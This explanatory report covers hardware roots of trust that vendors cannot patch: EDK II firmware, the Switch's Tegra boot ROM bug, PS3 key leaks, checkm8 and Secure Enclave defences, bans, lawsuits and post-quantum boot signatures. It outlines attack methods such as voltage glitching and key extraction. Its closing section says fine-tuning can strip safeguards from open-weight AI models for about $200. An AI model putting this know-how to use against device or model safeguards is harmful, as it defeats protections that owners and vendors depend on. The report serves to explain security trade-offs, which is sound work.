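The EDK II bug closely resembles the one in the Tegra X1: code that runs before the operating system uses a wrong length and overflows a fixed buffer with outside data. The affected code lets a computer load its operating system over a network. An attacker who can reach the computer during that short period sends it oversized error messages. This always crashes the machine, and an attacker who knows its firmware version can run code on it. Google's team used the bug to switch off the firmware's signature checks and start an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot, the setting that should have prevented this, was still on.

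The EDK II bug is worse in one way, because the attacker doesn't need physical access to the computer. But computers store this firmware in memory that the manufacturer can update. The project accepted a fix on October 15, 2026, and the server maker HPE's corrected firmware was dated November 11 to 13, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026).

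Even so, fixes take time, because each manufacturer has to build and test its own version and server owners have to install it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. In the meantime, an attacker can study the published fix.

AI may shorten this delay as well. The Anthropic model that found the flaw also wrote a fix, tests for the fix and versions of it for older releases. The company's researchers checked this work before sending the fix to the project. A chipmaker can use the same kind of model to search a boot ROM for bugs before manufacturing begins. After the chips are sold, a model can still find a bug and write a correct patch, but the patch can't be installed on the chip.

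## What can a vendor still do for devices already sold?

A vendor that can't patch the chip can still replace the keys its software uses, strengthen a part of the device that the attack didn't reach, ban modified devices from its online services, or go to court. Nintendo, Sony and Apple have between them tried all four. Nintendo's new keys reportedly lasted four days, while Apple's restriction on three iPhone models still blocked a leading forensic company more than a year later.

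### New keys for the Switch

Nintendo had prepared for stolen keys when it designed the Switch. Switchbrew describes 32 packages of keys, called keyblobs, that the factory wrote to each console's storage. The contents were the same on every console, but the factory encrypted them differently for each one. System software up to version 2.3.0 used the first keyblob, and Nintendo had moved to the sixth by version 6.0.0. Someone who stole keys by attacking the bootloader therefore had to repeat the attack each time Nintendo switched keyblobs.

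The reserve keyblobs were no help once the boot ROM was compromised. The keys to all 32 keyblobs depended on two secrets in the chip: the secure boot key and a key produced by TSEC, a separate security processor inside the Tegra. Anyone who extracted both from one console could open every keyblob, including the 26 that Nintendo hadn't used yet.

Version 6.2.0, released on November 19, 2018, abandoned the keyblobs. TSEC's firmware now produced a root key, from which the system derived its other keys. TSEC was a sensible choice because some of its secrets are accessible only to code that Nvidia has authenticated, so an attacker who controlled the main processors didn't automatically control TSEC. Switchbrew's *6.2.0* reproduces the official change log, which lists only "general system stability improvements".

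On November 23, a hacker called motezazer tweeted "6.2.0 cracked" and posted hashes of two of the new keys, according to Neowin (2018). The hashes didn't reveal the keys, but anyone who later extracted the keys could use the hashes to check the claim. Some people had expected hackers to need weeks to get past the new design.

Nintendo had difficulty protecting the new keys because every Switch had to derive them by itself at each startup, even if hackers controlled it from the first moment. The update also burned a fuse to stop owners from going back to older software, but a boot ROM exploit can bypass the fuse check. Nintendo still benefited because owners had to install 6.2.0 to keep using its online store.

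### How Sony closed updated PlayStation 3s

In January 2011, hackers could sign PS3 software as if they were Sony. At the end of the month, Sony released system software version 3.56, which used new signing keys and safe nonces, so nobody could calculate the new keys from the signatures. Sony also changed the update installer to accept only packages signed with the new keys. Owners who installed 3.56 could no longer install modified system software in the usual way.

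Sony couldn't ban the old keys without also blocking every game it had already sold. But it knew which programs it had signed, so it could give the console a whitelist of their hashes and let a program with an old signature run only if its hash was on the list. A forger could sign any program with an old key but couldn't give it the same hash as a genuine game.

The evidence that Sony whitelisted existing content is thin but fits what happened. *Rumour*, a 2011 forum post by the user win7holic, reposted a news item reporting that versions after 3.55 used a whitelist to block homebrew (software that hobbyists write without the vendor's approval). Make's *PS3 Root Key Found* had described a whitelist as a likely fix but noted that an owner could get around it by using special hardware to write altered system software straight into the console's flash memory. The altered software would not have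 to enforce the whitelist, and metldr, the program that checked the other loaders, would still approve it.

Version 3.60 stopped relying on metldr. According to PSDevWiki, Sony moved the loaders into lv0, an earlier stage that an update could replace and whose own key had not yet leaked. Hackers who wanted to alter the new loaders had to break lv0 first. Owners of older consoles could still open the console and write version 3.55 back into the flash memory, but this took equipment and skill.

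Make's *New PS3 firmware hacked within hours* reported that the hacker Youness Alaoui had unpacked version 3.56 and published its "signing keys" less than a day after its release. Alaoui had probably published the keys that a console uses to decrypt and check the update. They can't have been Sony's private keys, because almost two years later GamesIndustry.biz wrote that only Sony could produce code that ran on consoles with version 3.56 or higher.

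Keeping the new software secret proved harder. In 2011 someone extracted decryption keys from Sony's latest updates, and a group used them to sell TrueBlue, a USB dongle that let consoles still running version 3.55 play newer games. Another group, the Three Musketeers, found the key for lv0 and apparently meant to keep it private, but an associate seems to have sold it. The Register's *'Regular' PS3 gamers who've cancelled credit cards?* (2012) named the Chinese group BlueDisk-CFW, which had planned to charge for a tool. The Three Musketeers then released the key in October 2012 so that nobody could profit from it.

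Sony could not change the lv0 key on consoles it had sold, because each console needed that key to read every future update. Sony could add more layers of encryption, but hackers could now start from the same point as the console and decrypt each layer.

| Console | After version 3.60 | After the lv0 key leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Still on version 3.55 or older | Could run altered software, but newer games needed keys that someone had extracted from an update | Could run altered copies of Sony's newest software, and newer games |
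| Updated to 3.56 or later | Ran only Sony's software, unless someone rewrote the flash memory | No change |

GamesIndustry.biz guessed that the vast majority of PS3s in use were already in the second group, which limited the damage to game sales. Those consoles stayed closed to ordinary owners until late 2017, when hackers released PS3Xploit, a set of tools that used the PS3's web browser to overwrite system files on older models, letting owners install altered software. By then, Sony's defense had lasted almost seven years and the PlayStation 4 had been on sale for four.

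Sony's new keys lasted much longer than Nintendo's because PS3 hackers relied on forged signatures to get their code into the console, and Sony could keep them out by rejecting the forgeries. Switch hackers needed no signature, because the boot ROM ran their code before checking anything.

### The Secure Enclave after a DFU start

Apple was better able to respond to checkm8 because the exploit didn't give attackers control of the Secure Enclave. Apple ships the Enclave's operating system, sepOS, with iOS updates, so it could change how the Enclave behaved on phones whose main boot ROM couldn't be patched.

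The team behind the checkra1n jailbreak found that Apple changed the Secure Enclave in iOS 14, released in 2020. The Enclave now crashes the device if it receives a request to decrypt user data after a start from DFU mode, which checkm8 needs. The exploit still worked, but the phone couldn't open its owner's files afterward.

The change applied to the A10 and later chips, except the T2 in Macs and the chips in Apple TVs. The A9 and older chips didn't get it, and checkra1n supported them on iOS 14 straight away.

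Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes* describes a related hardware protection. From the A10 onward, the Enclave includes an extra bit when it calculates keys from the UID, the secret number in its fuses. The bit is 1 for keys that require the passcode and 0 for the rest. Changing the bit produces a completely different key, so an Enclave that can't set it to 1 can't compute the keys to passcode-protected files. On the A12, the Enclave's boot ROM locks the bit if the main processor has entered DFU mode, and even sepOS can't unlock it.

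According to Apple, the A12 was also the first chip whose main boot ROM records a DFU start in a register that the Enclave uses to limit access to data. On the A10 and A11, the protection seems to have depended on sepOS, which let Apple add it years after selling the phones but also let anyone who took over the Enclave remove it.

On the A10, the checkra1n team used the recently disclosed Blackbird flaw in the Enclave's boot ROM to take control of the Enclave and disable the new check. An examiner who knew the passcode could again extract data from an iPhone 7.

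Nobody has published an equivalent flaw for the A11, the chip in the iPhone 8, 8 Plus and X. To jailbreak one of these phones on iOS 14, users had to give up their passcode and Face ID or fingerprint unlocking, as iDownloadBlog warned. Forensic examiners who knew the passcode could use the same workaround by starting the phone normally, unlocking it, turning off the passcode in the settings and then using checkm8. According to *Using and Troubleshooting the checkm8 Exploit* (Afonin, 2023), turning off the passcode deletes some data, such as downloaded Exchange mail and Apple Pay transactions, so the examiner alters the evidence while collecting it.

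iOS 16 removed that workaround. Katalov (2022), in *iOS 16*, reported for Elcomsoft that checkm8 extraction no longer worked on these phones if the owner had ever set a passcode since first setting up the device. Turning it off made no difference. ElcomSoft's *The Implications of Resetting the Screen Lock Passcode in iOS Forensics* explains that the data now always depends on keys that the Enclave disables after a DFU start.

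The update also stopped the limited data extraction that had been possible without the passcode. The extracted data had included a list of installed apps, message drafts and some media files, according to ElcomSoft's *iOS 14.2, iOS 12.4.9, the Updated checkra1n 0.12 Jailbreak*.

| Chip | iOS 14 and 15, passcode known | Version 16, passcode known |
|---|---|---|
| A9 and older | Extraction works | Works on iPads (no iPhone with these chips received iOS 16) |
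| A10 | Apple blocked extraction, but hackers got around this with Blackbird | Works on iPads (the iPhone 7 did not receive iOS 16) |
| A11 | Works only after someone turns the passcode off | Does not work if the owner ever set a passcode |

Elcomsoft later found a way to avoid removing the passcode on several of the iPads, but it doesn't work on the three A11 phones running iOS 14 and 15.

Most of this evidence comes from Elcomsoft, which sells extraction tools. It has a commercial reason to exaggerate what it can extract, so its admission that it can't get into an updated iPhone X is fairly believable. Katalov noted that other companies had announced support for iOS 16 after testing early versions, before Apple's final release broke their methods. Afonin's October 2023 summary still listed the A11 phones on iOS 16 as closed. A company or government may have a private method.

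Apple's fix also made it harder to plant altered software on an unattended A11 phone. If an attacker starts the phone through DFU mode, it can't decrypt the owner's data even with the right passcode, so the owner would probably notice.

The fix protects only phones whose owners install it. A phone that police seized while it was running iOS 15 stays on iOS 15, and the exploit still works on it.

### Shutting altered consoles out of online services

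Nintendo still controls its own servers, even though it can't control what an altered Switch runs. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is “Unstoppable”* summarizes the hacker SciresM's analysis of how a Switch gets permission to play a game online. The console first asks Nintendo for a token that lets it connect, then signs in to the player's account, and then asks for another token for the particular game.

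| What the server checks | What the console has to present | What Nintendo can detect |
|---|---|---|
| The console | A certificate that the factory stored in it, different for each console | A console that Nintendo has banned |
| A game on a card | Data that identifies the individual card | Data from a different game, or the same card's data on several consoles |
| A downloaded game | A signed ticket naming the console and the buyer's account | A copy that someone else bought |

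An attacker who controls the boot ROM can make the console send anything, but still can't create a new certificate that Nintendo's servers recognize or a ticket with a valid signature. The attacker could copy a certificate from another Switch, but Nintendo can ban that certificate too. On the Nintendo 3DS, an earlier handheld, Nintendo couldn't tell which console was making a request, and pirates could use data from one game card to go online with a different game.

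Sony relied more on a shared secret. Each PS3 had its own identifier, but consoles also used a "pass phrase" in the system software to connect to the PlayStation Network. Sony locked out hacked consoles after the 2011 break, but then someone leaked the pass phrase. Sony changed it, and the new one leaked too. After the lv0 key became public, hackers could read any new pass phrase in the update that delivered it. A secret shared by every console gives little protection once someone extracts it from one of them, whereas a stolen Switch certificate exposes only one unit.

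GamesIndustry.biz described Microsoft as much more aggressive than Sony about banning altered consoles, but in 2012 pirates could still use copied Xbox 360 games on Microsoft's network fairly easily.

A ban has no effect on someone who plays only offline. Lifehacker Australia explained that Nintendo checks a Switch's certificates when the console connects, so the company shouldn't be able to detect piracy on one that never does. It cautioned that the system software could still record what the owner played and report it later. Owners of altered Switches had to choose between pirated games and online play, and many people who only wanted single-player games would have lost little by staying offline.

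Bans can also affect people who did nothing wrong, because Nintendo applies them to the console or game card, not to a person. GameRevolution warned in 2018 that bans on cards could affect people who later bought them second-hand. The problem grew with the Switch 2 in 2025. Nobody had broken its root of trust, but some owners used the MIG Switch, a cartridge that can hold copies of many games.

MobileSyrup reported in June 2025 that Nintendo was banning Switch 2s that had used this cartridge, including one whose owner had copied only games they had bought. Banned consoles lost online play, the online store and cloud saves. Days later, Android Authority's *The secondhand Switch 2 market is already a minefield of bricked consoles* (2025) described people buying used consoles that Nintendo had already banned. According to LevelUp's *Nintendo’s Strict Anti-Piracy Policy Is Creating A Problem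 For Secondhand Switch 2*, one buyer got a $50 discount on a returned Switch 2 at Walmart and saw the error code during setup, and the store took the console back.

Tom's Hardware pointed out that a banned Switch 2 can still play ordinary cartridges, though without updates, so calling it "bricked" is an exaggeration. But it can't install games from Game-Key Cards, which contain only permission to download the game. Nintendo also changed its license terms in May 2025 to say that it may disable a console entirely.

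Some owners got their access back. PC Gamer's *Nintendo banned a Switch 2 user for playing second-hand games* reported that Nintendo lifted one ban after the owner proved he had bought his used games through Facebook Marketplace. In September 2026, many owners who denied any piracy found their consoles banned, according to Notebookcheck's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games* (2026), which relied on social media posts, including at least 150 on a Chinese network. Within two days, several owners wrote that their consoles worked again and that Nintendo's support staff had blamed a server error.

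These reports don't show how often Nintendo bans the wrong people, because owners with a grievance are the most likely to post and some may be lying. They do show that bans can hurt buyers of used consoles, who can't see whether the last owner used a pirate cartridge.

### What the courts could reach

Sony sued George Hotz on January 11, 2011, for publishing the PS3 loaders' keys. It accused him of breaking the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law against bypassing copy protection, as well as computer-crime laws and his contract with Sony. Hotz denied the claims and argued that the California court had no authority over him. On January 27 the court temporarily ordered him to stop distributing his work. By then the keys had been public for 25 days, and the order couldn't retrieve the copies others had made.

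The case settled before any judge ruled on whether publishing the keys was illegal. The US District Court's *Final Judgment Upon Consent and Permanent Injunction* (2011) forbids Hotz from bypassing the protections in any Sony product or distributing tools or keys for doing so. He would owe $10,000 for each violation, with each download of a prohibited file counted separately, up to a cap of $250,000. In PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011), Hotz said that "it was never my intention to cause any users trouble". *Sony, Hotz Settle PS3 Hacking Lawsuit* (Graft, 2011) reported that the action against fail0verflow was also over.

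The lawsuit may have discouraged other hackers, but it did little to protect PS3s. Sony's updates did far more.

In 2020, US prosecutors charged three men over Team Xecuter's sale of hacking products for the Switch and other consoles. Gary Bowser, a Canadian who handled much of the group's publicity and sales, pleaded guilty in 2021, and in February 2022 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and $10 million in a separate lawsuit.

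A prosecution can shut down a company that takes payments and ships goods, but it can't do much about a free exploit that thousands of people have already downloaded. Hawking compares this to the record industry's experience in the 2000s, when suing the file-sharing service Napster was much easier than suing everyone who shared songs.

The DMCA bans even a device's owner from bypassing a "technological measure" that controls access to a copyrighted work. The Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions every three years. The list in force in October 2026 lets owners jailbreak phones, smart TVs, voice assistants and routers, but not consoles. The general repair exemption covers only the optical drive on a console, and the owner must restore any protection they disabled. A separate exemption allows good-faith security research.

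US law therefore treats similar exploits differently. The owner of an iPhone X may use checkm8 to install other software, but the owner of a Switch may not use Fusée Gelée to run Linux. The exemptions cover only bypassing the protection, not selling tools for it. On its website, Nintendo describes importing, marketing, selling or distributing such devices as illegal, citing court decisions in many countries.

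### How much harm did the breaks do?

The number of exposed devices is the easiest figure to find and one of the least useful for measuring harm. Osborne, in *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units*, repeats a forum user's figure of nearly 20 million vulnerable Switches in July 2018. Nintendo's sales reports support this, giving 19.67 million by the end of June. (Osborne adds that consoles with version 5 of the system software were safe, which can't be right for a boot ROM bug.) Nintendo went on to sell more than 150 million Switches, so about 13% had the original flaw, but nobody knows how many of their owners used it.

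In Bowser's case, the US Department of Justice put game companies' losses at more than $65 million. That amount is also a threshold in the federal sentencing table, where higher losses lead to longer recommended sentences, so the figure looks more like an estimate made to place him in a sentencing category than a count of lost sales. It also covers products for several consoles, not just the Switch.

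Nintendo also sued the company behind Yuzu, a program that imitates a Switch on a PC, in February 2024. Yuzu did not include the keys needed to decrypt games, so users had to supply their own, which Nintendo argued came from hacked consoles. The damage from a root-of-trust break can extend beyond the hacked consoles, because any number of people who don't own a Switch can use the keys from one.

In its complaint against the developers of the Switch emulator Yuzu, Nintendo alleged that people illegally downloaded *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom* more than a million times before its release in May 2023. At the US price of $70, Nintendo would have lost $70 million in sales if every download had replaced a purchase. But some of those people would never have bought the game, and others probably bought it later. The game sold more than 10 million copies in its first three days. Yuzu's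 developers settled within about a week, agreeing to pay $2.4 million and end the project, so no court tested Nintendo's figures.

Nintendo's reported Switch sales, shown in the table in millions, give some indication of how bad the damage could have been. The exploits became public in April 2018, at the start of the second year.

| Year ending in March | Consoles sold | Games sold |
|---|---|---|
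| 2018 | 15.05 | 63.51 |
| 2019 | 16.95 | 118.55 |
| 2020 | 21.03 | 168.72 |
| 2021 | 28.83 | 230.88 |

Piracy didn't destroy the market for Switch games. But we can't conclude from the sales figures that it did no harm, because we don't know what Nintendo would have sold without the break. Most consoles sold after mid-2018 didn't have the bug, and the pandemic increased demand in 2020. A hackable console may also attract some buyers, as TorrentFreak noted, which would raise hardware sales while reducing game sales.

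The harm to phone owners is harder to estimate, because they may never find out that a thief or an abusive partner has searched their phone.

### What owners and researchers gained

The checkm8 exploit helped security researchers because Apple normally gives outsiders very little access to the software they want to examine. Trail of Bits jokingly compared exploitable iPhones to the "research devices" Apple had talked about releasing. Anyone, including hostile researchers, can buy an old iPhone and check whether Apple's security works as described.

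After the PS3's signing keys became public, hackers restored OtherOS, a feature owners had paid for, and removed the block on its use of 3D graphics. On the Switch, hobbyists wrote their own programs and ran games made for the GameCube, a Nintendo console from 2001.

Some of these uses keep old products working after the vendor has lost interest. Fans of the PS3 game series *LittleBigPlanet* run their own servers so people can still play together online. Players need altered system software to connect, because the game has to be patched to use a different server. Sony's recent PS3 updates mainly add keys for new Blu-ray films, but installing an update removes the altered software. The fan site LBP Union therefore tells players not to install Sony's updates directly, but to wait until hackers have prepared a modified version.

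## What can be changed only in new chips?

Nintendo could correct the Switch's boot ROM in new consoles but not in those it had already sold. Corrected consoles were on sale by July 10, 2018, 78 days after the USB bug became public. Nintendo did not have to wait for a redesigned chip because the boot ROM in Tegra chips can be corrected at the factory.

### Corrections stored in fuses

Changing a boot ROM normally means changing the masks from which the chipmaker prints the circuit, which is slow and expensive. Tegra chips also support "ipatches", small corrections stored in fuses. Switchbrew's *Fuses* explains that the boot ROM reads the fuses at power-on and uses them to set up a circuit that intercepts the processor's reads from the ROM. When the processor fetches from a patched address, the circuit returns the replacement instead of the faulty instruction, which remains in the ROM.

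The fuses can hold 2,560 bits (320 bytes) of patches, enough to replace a few instructions and add some short routines. The first Switches already carried several ipatches, most of them also found on other devices with the same chip.

The factory writes the patches, called ipatches, into fuses and then burns another fuse that marks the chip as a finished product. Temkin found that burning this fuse blocks access to the fuses that hold the patches, so Nintendo could not use an update to add a patch to a console that had left the factory. The lock serves the same purpose as making the boot ROM read-only. An ipatch can replace any instruction in the boot ROM, including the one that rejects a bad signature, so an attacker who could add one would keep control permanently.

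Nintendo corrected the original model in two ways, according to Switchbrew, and later replaced the chip.

| Switch | What changed | Effect on the USB bug |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | – | The host can make the boot ROM copy 65,535 bytes |
| First corrected batch | A fuse setting moves recovery mode to a different USB controller | Recovery mode presumably avoids the faulty code |
| Second corrected batch | An ipatch clears the upper 8 bits of the requested length | The boot ROM copies at most 255 bytes |
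| Mariko, the redesigned chip | Recovery mode always uses the other controller | Fusée Gelée does not work |

The second correction leaves the original mistake in place. The boot ROM still lets the host set the length of a two-byte reply, so it can copy 253 bytes too many. But each USB buffer in recovery mode holds blocks of 4,096 bytes, so the 255 bytes fit inside it and never reach the stack.

Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* reported that the July consoles came with system software 4.1, which had a different flaw that hackers could use. SciresM, who first reported the corrected units, advised anyone who wanted a hackable Switch not to update. The 4.1 flaw was in software, so Nintendo could fix it on every console whose owner installed the newer version.

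### What modchips did to the corrected Switches

Nintendo began selling consoles with the Mariko chip in the second half of 2019. The chip's new boot ROM also needed corrections, and Switchbrew lists ten ipatches for it. One works around a fuse that the factory failed to set on some units.

Several of the other patches make attacks on recovery mode harder. One clears secret keys from the chip before recovery mode accepts a message, so an attacker who breaks in at that point can steal much less. Another doubles the maximum length of the random pauses in the boot ROM, which makes it harder to time a glitch.

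Two more patches detect a skipped signature check. The first writes a fixed number to the stack before the check, and the second reads the same location afterward, when it should hold zero. If the original number is still there, the check probably never ran, and the boot ROM stops. If the location holds any other nonzero value, the boot ROM erases the program it has received.

Hackers still got past these defenses. In 2020 Team Xecuter began selling SX Core and SX Lite, modchips that an owner or repair shop solders inside the console. A modchip disturbs the processor's voltage at startup, repeatedly if necessary, until the boot ROM accepts a bootloader it should have rejected. The modchips worked on corrected Switches and on consoles with the Mariko chip. They attack a normal startup from the console's own storage, so the patches that guard recovery messages don't stop them. Other makers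 copied the design after US prosecutors charged members of the group, and hobbyists later published a version for a microcontroller board that costs a few dollars.

Still, the new hardware made hacking a Switch much less convenient. Owners of an original Switch needed only a free program, a cable and a piece of wire. Owners of a newer one need a modchip, and installing it means opening the console and soldering to very small parts near the processor, where a slip can destroy the console. Many people who would have tried the original method would have to pay someone to install a modchip.

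### A revision does nothing for consoles already sold

Sony also made later PS3s harder to break. The factory encrypted the first loaders separately for each console, so it could give newly made consoles different loaders. From about 2011, Sony built PS3s with a replacement for metldr that did not accept the key Hotz had published. Owners of these models could not install the permanent modified system software that worked on older ones. In 2019 hackers released a way to run unofficial programs on them, but it relied on a software flaw and owners had to activate it again after every restart.

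There appears to be no public evidence that any PS5 on sale has new ROM keys. Wccftech predicted a new model with different keys, and Outlook Respawn's *Why the PS5 BootROM leak is a major blow to Sony's security* described such a model as the only real solution, but neither reported that Sony had made one.

New keys alone might not keep much of the boot code secret. Sony would have to encrypt each bootloader separately for old and new consoles. Hackers could decrypt the old consoles' copy with the leaked keys, and if the new consoles' copy contained nearly the same code, they would learn nearly as much about the new consoles. To prevent this, Sony would have to give the new model substantially different boot code or stop updating the old one.

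A revision is therefore more useful the earlier it comes in a product's life. Nintendo sold about 87% of its Switch consoles after hackers broke the system. By contrast, Sony had sold more than 60 million PS5s, by Wccftech's count, before the keys leaked.

The old units remain in use, and the flaw can make them more desirable. Sellers advertise used Switches as "unpatched", and buyers check the serial numbers. Outlook Respawn described PS5 owners urging one another to turn off automatic updates in the hope of a future exploit. Some customers therefore have a reason to keep faulty products that a vendor would normally expect them to replace.

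MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, notes that owners may have to withdraw and replace flawed devices. Nintendo had little reason to replace its customers' Switches. At the US price of $300, replacing the 19.67 million sold by the end of June 2018 would have cost about $5.9 billion. Even if the consoles cost much less to make, replacing them would have cost far more than the $65 million in losses that prosecutors attributed to Team Xecuter. Replacement makes more sense for a hospital or a power company, where the damage from one compromised device could exceed the price of a new one.

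### What designers can prepare before release

Designers can make a new chip's boot ROM safer by leaving code out. The Xbox One's boot ROM has only about 19 kilobytes of code, and Bliss, the attack that broke the console, relied on voltage glitches rather than a programming mistake. But much of the risky code, such as USB recovery, is there to revive devices with corrupted storage, so a vendor that removes it has to repair more devices itself or scrap them. As a compromise, the boot ROM in Apple's A14 keeps USB recovery but restricts which memory the USB controller can reach.

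Spare key slots would help a vendor whose signing key becomes known. The factory burns the hashes of several public keys into the chip, and a later update can set a fuse that cancels one of them. With 256-bit hashes, four keys take 1,024 fuse bits. The vendor has to keep the private keys in different places so that one theft doesn't expose them all. It must also protect the cancellation command, because an attacker who cancelled every key would leave the device unable to start. Such slots might have let Sony secure the PS3 again if metldr had used them and Sony had signed correctly with the spare key.

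Nintendo's keyblobs on the Switch were spares too, but they all became useless once hackers read the secrets behind them out of the chip. Spare public keys don't have this weakness, because reading them doesn't help anyone forge a signature. But they don't help against a boot ROM bug that skips the signature check.

If every device has its own secret keys, extracting the keys from one device doesn't expose the others. MITRE's entry lists shared secrets as one reason devices remain vulnerable after a flaw becomes known. But the factory then has to generate and install a different key for each unit, and the vendor may later have to prepare separate files for each one. On the PS3, shared AES keys helped the hackers, but root keys unique to each console kept Sony from replacing metldr with an update.

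A separate security processor can protect secrets after the main processor is compromised, but it needs more chip area and a second boot ROM, which may have its own permanent flaw. Apple's Secure Enclave did this well on most iPhones, although the Blackbird exploit defeated it on some chips. Attackers defeated Nintendo's use of TSEC on the Switch in four days, partly because the console's keys did not also depend on a passcode the attacker might not know, as an iPhone's do.

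Fault detection slows startup and can stop a healthy device if its power supply is noisy. The Xbox One's random pauses lengthened every startup and still did not stop Bliss, but the voltage detectors that Microsoft switched on later have apparently resisted attack so far. Mariko's check of the number on the stack was sensible, but it covered only one of the places where a glitch could help an attacker. Designers have to protect every decision that could let unsigned code run.

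Open review lets outsiders look for mistakes before the chip is manufactured and they become permanent. OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners announced in 2019, publishes the design of a security chip and the source code of its boot ROM. Attackers can read the code too, but secrecy didn't protect the Tegra X1. The old bug in EDK II shows that publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. OpenTitan's chips are too new for their record to show whether open designs are more secure.

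### When the signature algorithm is in the ROM

A chip with spare keys can still fail if they all use the same algorithm. Suppose a boot ROM can check only RSA signatures, and someone finds a fast way to factor the numbers in RSA public keys. Anyone could then compute the vendor's signing key from the matching public key. Storing only a hash of the public key in the chip wouldn't help, because the key itself arrives with every signed bootloader.

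If attackers could forge RSA signatures, the vendor could write a new bootloader that checks the kernel with a better algorithm. The boot ROM would run it, but it would also run an attacker's bootloader with a forged signature. Switching to a spare RSA key wouldn't help. Sony was in the same position after Hotz published the loaders' key, but a break in RSA would affect every company that had built the algorithm into its chips.

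A large quantum computer could break both RSA and ECDSA. Post-quantum cryptography uses mathematical problems that such a machine is not expected to solve. People often worry that spies are recording encrypted messages now to decrypt them later. In the mailing-list discussion *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Ounsworth (2025) proposed the name "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for the equivalent problem with signatures. A device made today may still trust the same key when someone becomes able to forge that key's signatures.

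The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets the cryptographic rules for classified and military systems. Its release of December 2, 2026, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, asks buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. The agency warned that these may be impossible to update after purchase and that some equipment will need replacing. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that new purchases for classified and military systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. For US agencies more generally, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) sets a goal of removing as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030.

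Some governments treat firmware signing as more urgent than encryption. GSMA, the mobile industry's association, has published a table of national guidance. An entry based on the Czech cybersecurity agency's advice gives 2030 or the early 2030s for encryption but "as soon as possible" for firmware and software signing.

Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA suggests larger versions of existing algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, for equipment that can't yet switch to new ones. Even that may be impossible for a boot ROM built to accept only 2,048-bit keys.

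### Signatures made from hashes

The NSA approves LMS and XMSS for signing firmware, two schemes whose security depends only on a hash function. A boot ROM already needs a hash function to check software, so these schemes add no new mathematical assumption that could fail.

In a simplified hash-based signature scheme for numbers from 0 to 15, the vendor picks a secret value and publishes the result of hashing it 15 times. The signature for 3 is the secret hashed 3 times. The device hashes it 12 more times and compares the result with the published value. Nobody can run the hash backward, but anyone could hash the signature once more to get a valid signature for 4. To prevent this, the vendor also uses a second secret to sign 15 minus the number, in this case 12. Raising the first number would then require lowering the second, which a forger can't do without reversing the hash.

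Each pair of secrets is safe for only one signature. If the vendor uses the same pair to sign 3 and later 9, a forger has the first secret hashed 3 times and the second hashed 6 times. The forger can hash these further to sign any number from 3 to 9. A similar mistake, repeating nonces, revealed the PS3's whole signing key. The vendor must keep a reliable record of which secrets it has used, even after restoring a backup.

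LMS combines many one-time keys in a tree of hashes, and the value at the top of the tree is the public key. A tree with 10 levels allows 1,024 (2^10) signatures, and one with 20 levels allows about a million. The NSA allows only versions with a single tree, as Stern (2024) explained on its behalf in *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0*. A vendor that puts such a key in ROM therefore has to decide in advance how many updates it might ever sign. Once the vendor has used all the signatures, it can't sign another update unless the chip has a spare key.

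The main alternatives avoid this record-keeping but have other drawbacks.

| Scheme | What its security depends on | NSA approval for firmware | Drawback for a boot ROM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS and XMSS | A hash function | Yes | The vendor must never reuse a one-time key |
| ML-DSA-87 | Problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points | Yes | Newer mathematics, harder to trust for decades |
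| SLH-DSA | A hash function | No | Large signatures that are slow to make |

In *Q Safe Secure Boot*, a presentation for PQShield, which sells post-quantum technology, Poschmann found "no silver bullet in sight". The slides favor mature schemes like LMS and XMSS because ROM code can't change, but report no practical hardware for guarding their signing keys. They also describe a conflict between governments. France, Germany and others require a hybrid, in which the device accepts software only if both a traditional signature and a post-quantum one are valid, so an attacker has to break both algorithms. Poschmann estimated that this doubles the startup time with ML-DSA. OpenTitan's boot ROM can make a similar double check with ECDSA and SLH-DSA, although the NSA doesn't approve SLH-DSA.

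Recent results support the case for a hybrid, or for relying on hashes alone. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was affected, but a company that had rushed HAWK into a boot ROM would have replaced an algorithm threatened by future quantum computers with one already weaker than it looked. In late November, Anthropic published further results on lattices that, Otto reported, made it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-DSA over the long term. The NSA kept ML-DSA on its approved list.

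The older algorithms may have weaknesses that can be exploited without a quantum computer. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

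They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The day before, Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected guesses from security experts. Several pointed to elliptic curves, but these guesses were based on inference and secondhand reports. We therefore can't tell from the statement whether any particular boot ROM is at risk. A vendor can still find out which algorithms its chips accept and which it could replace, and the NSA, in its release, asks the owners of sensitive systems to make that kind of inventory.

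## Do safeguards trained into released AI models fail in the same way?

Like the makers of these consoles and phones, developers of open-weight AI models can't repair their products after release. Anyone can download, run and alter a model, and the developer can't recall the copies. But the safeguards fail for a different reason. Hackers broke the Switch and the iPhone by finding mistakes in code meant to keep out unapproved software. An open-weight model contains no such code, so people can remove its safeguards by training it further. The safeguards that have lasted longest leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, but even these cost no more than about $200 of computing to undo in the cases researchers have priced.

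### What the developer gives away

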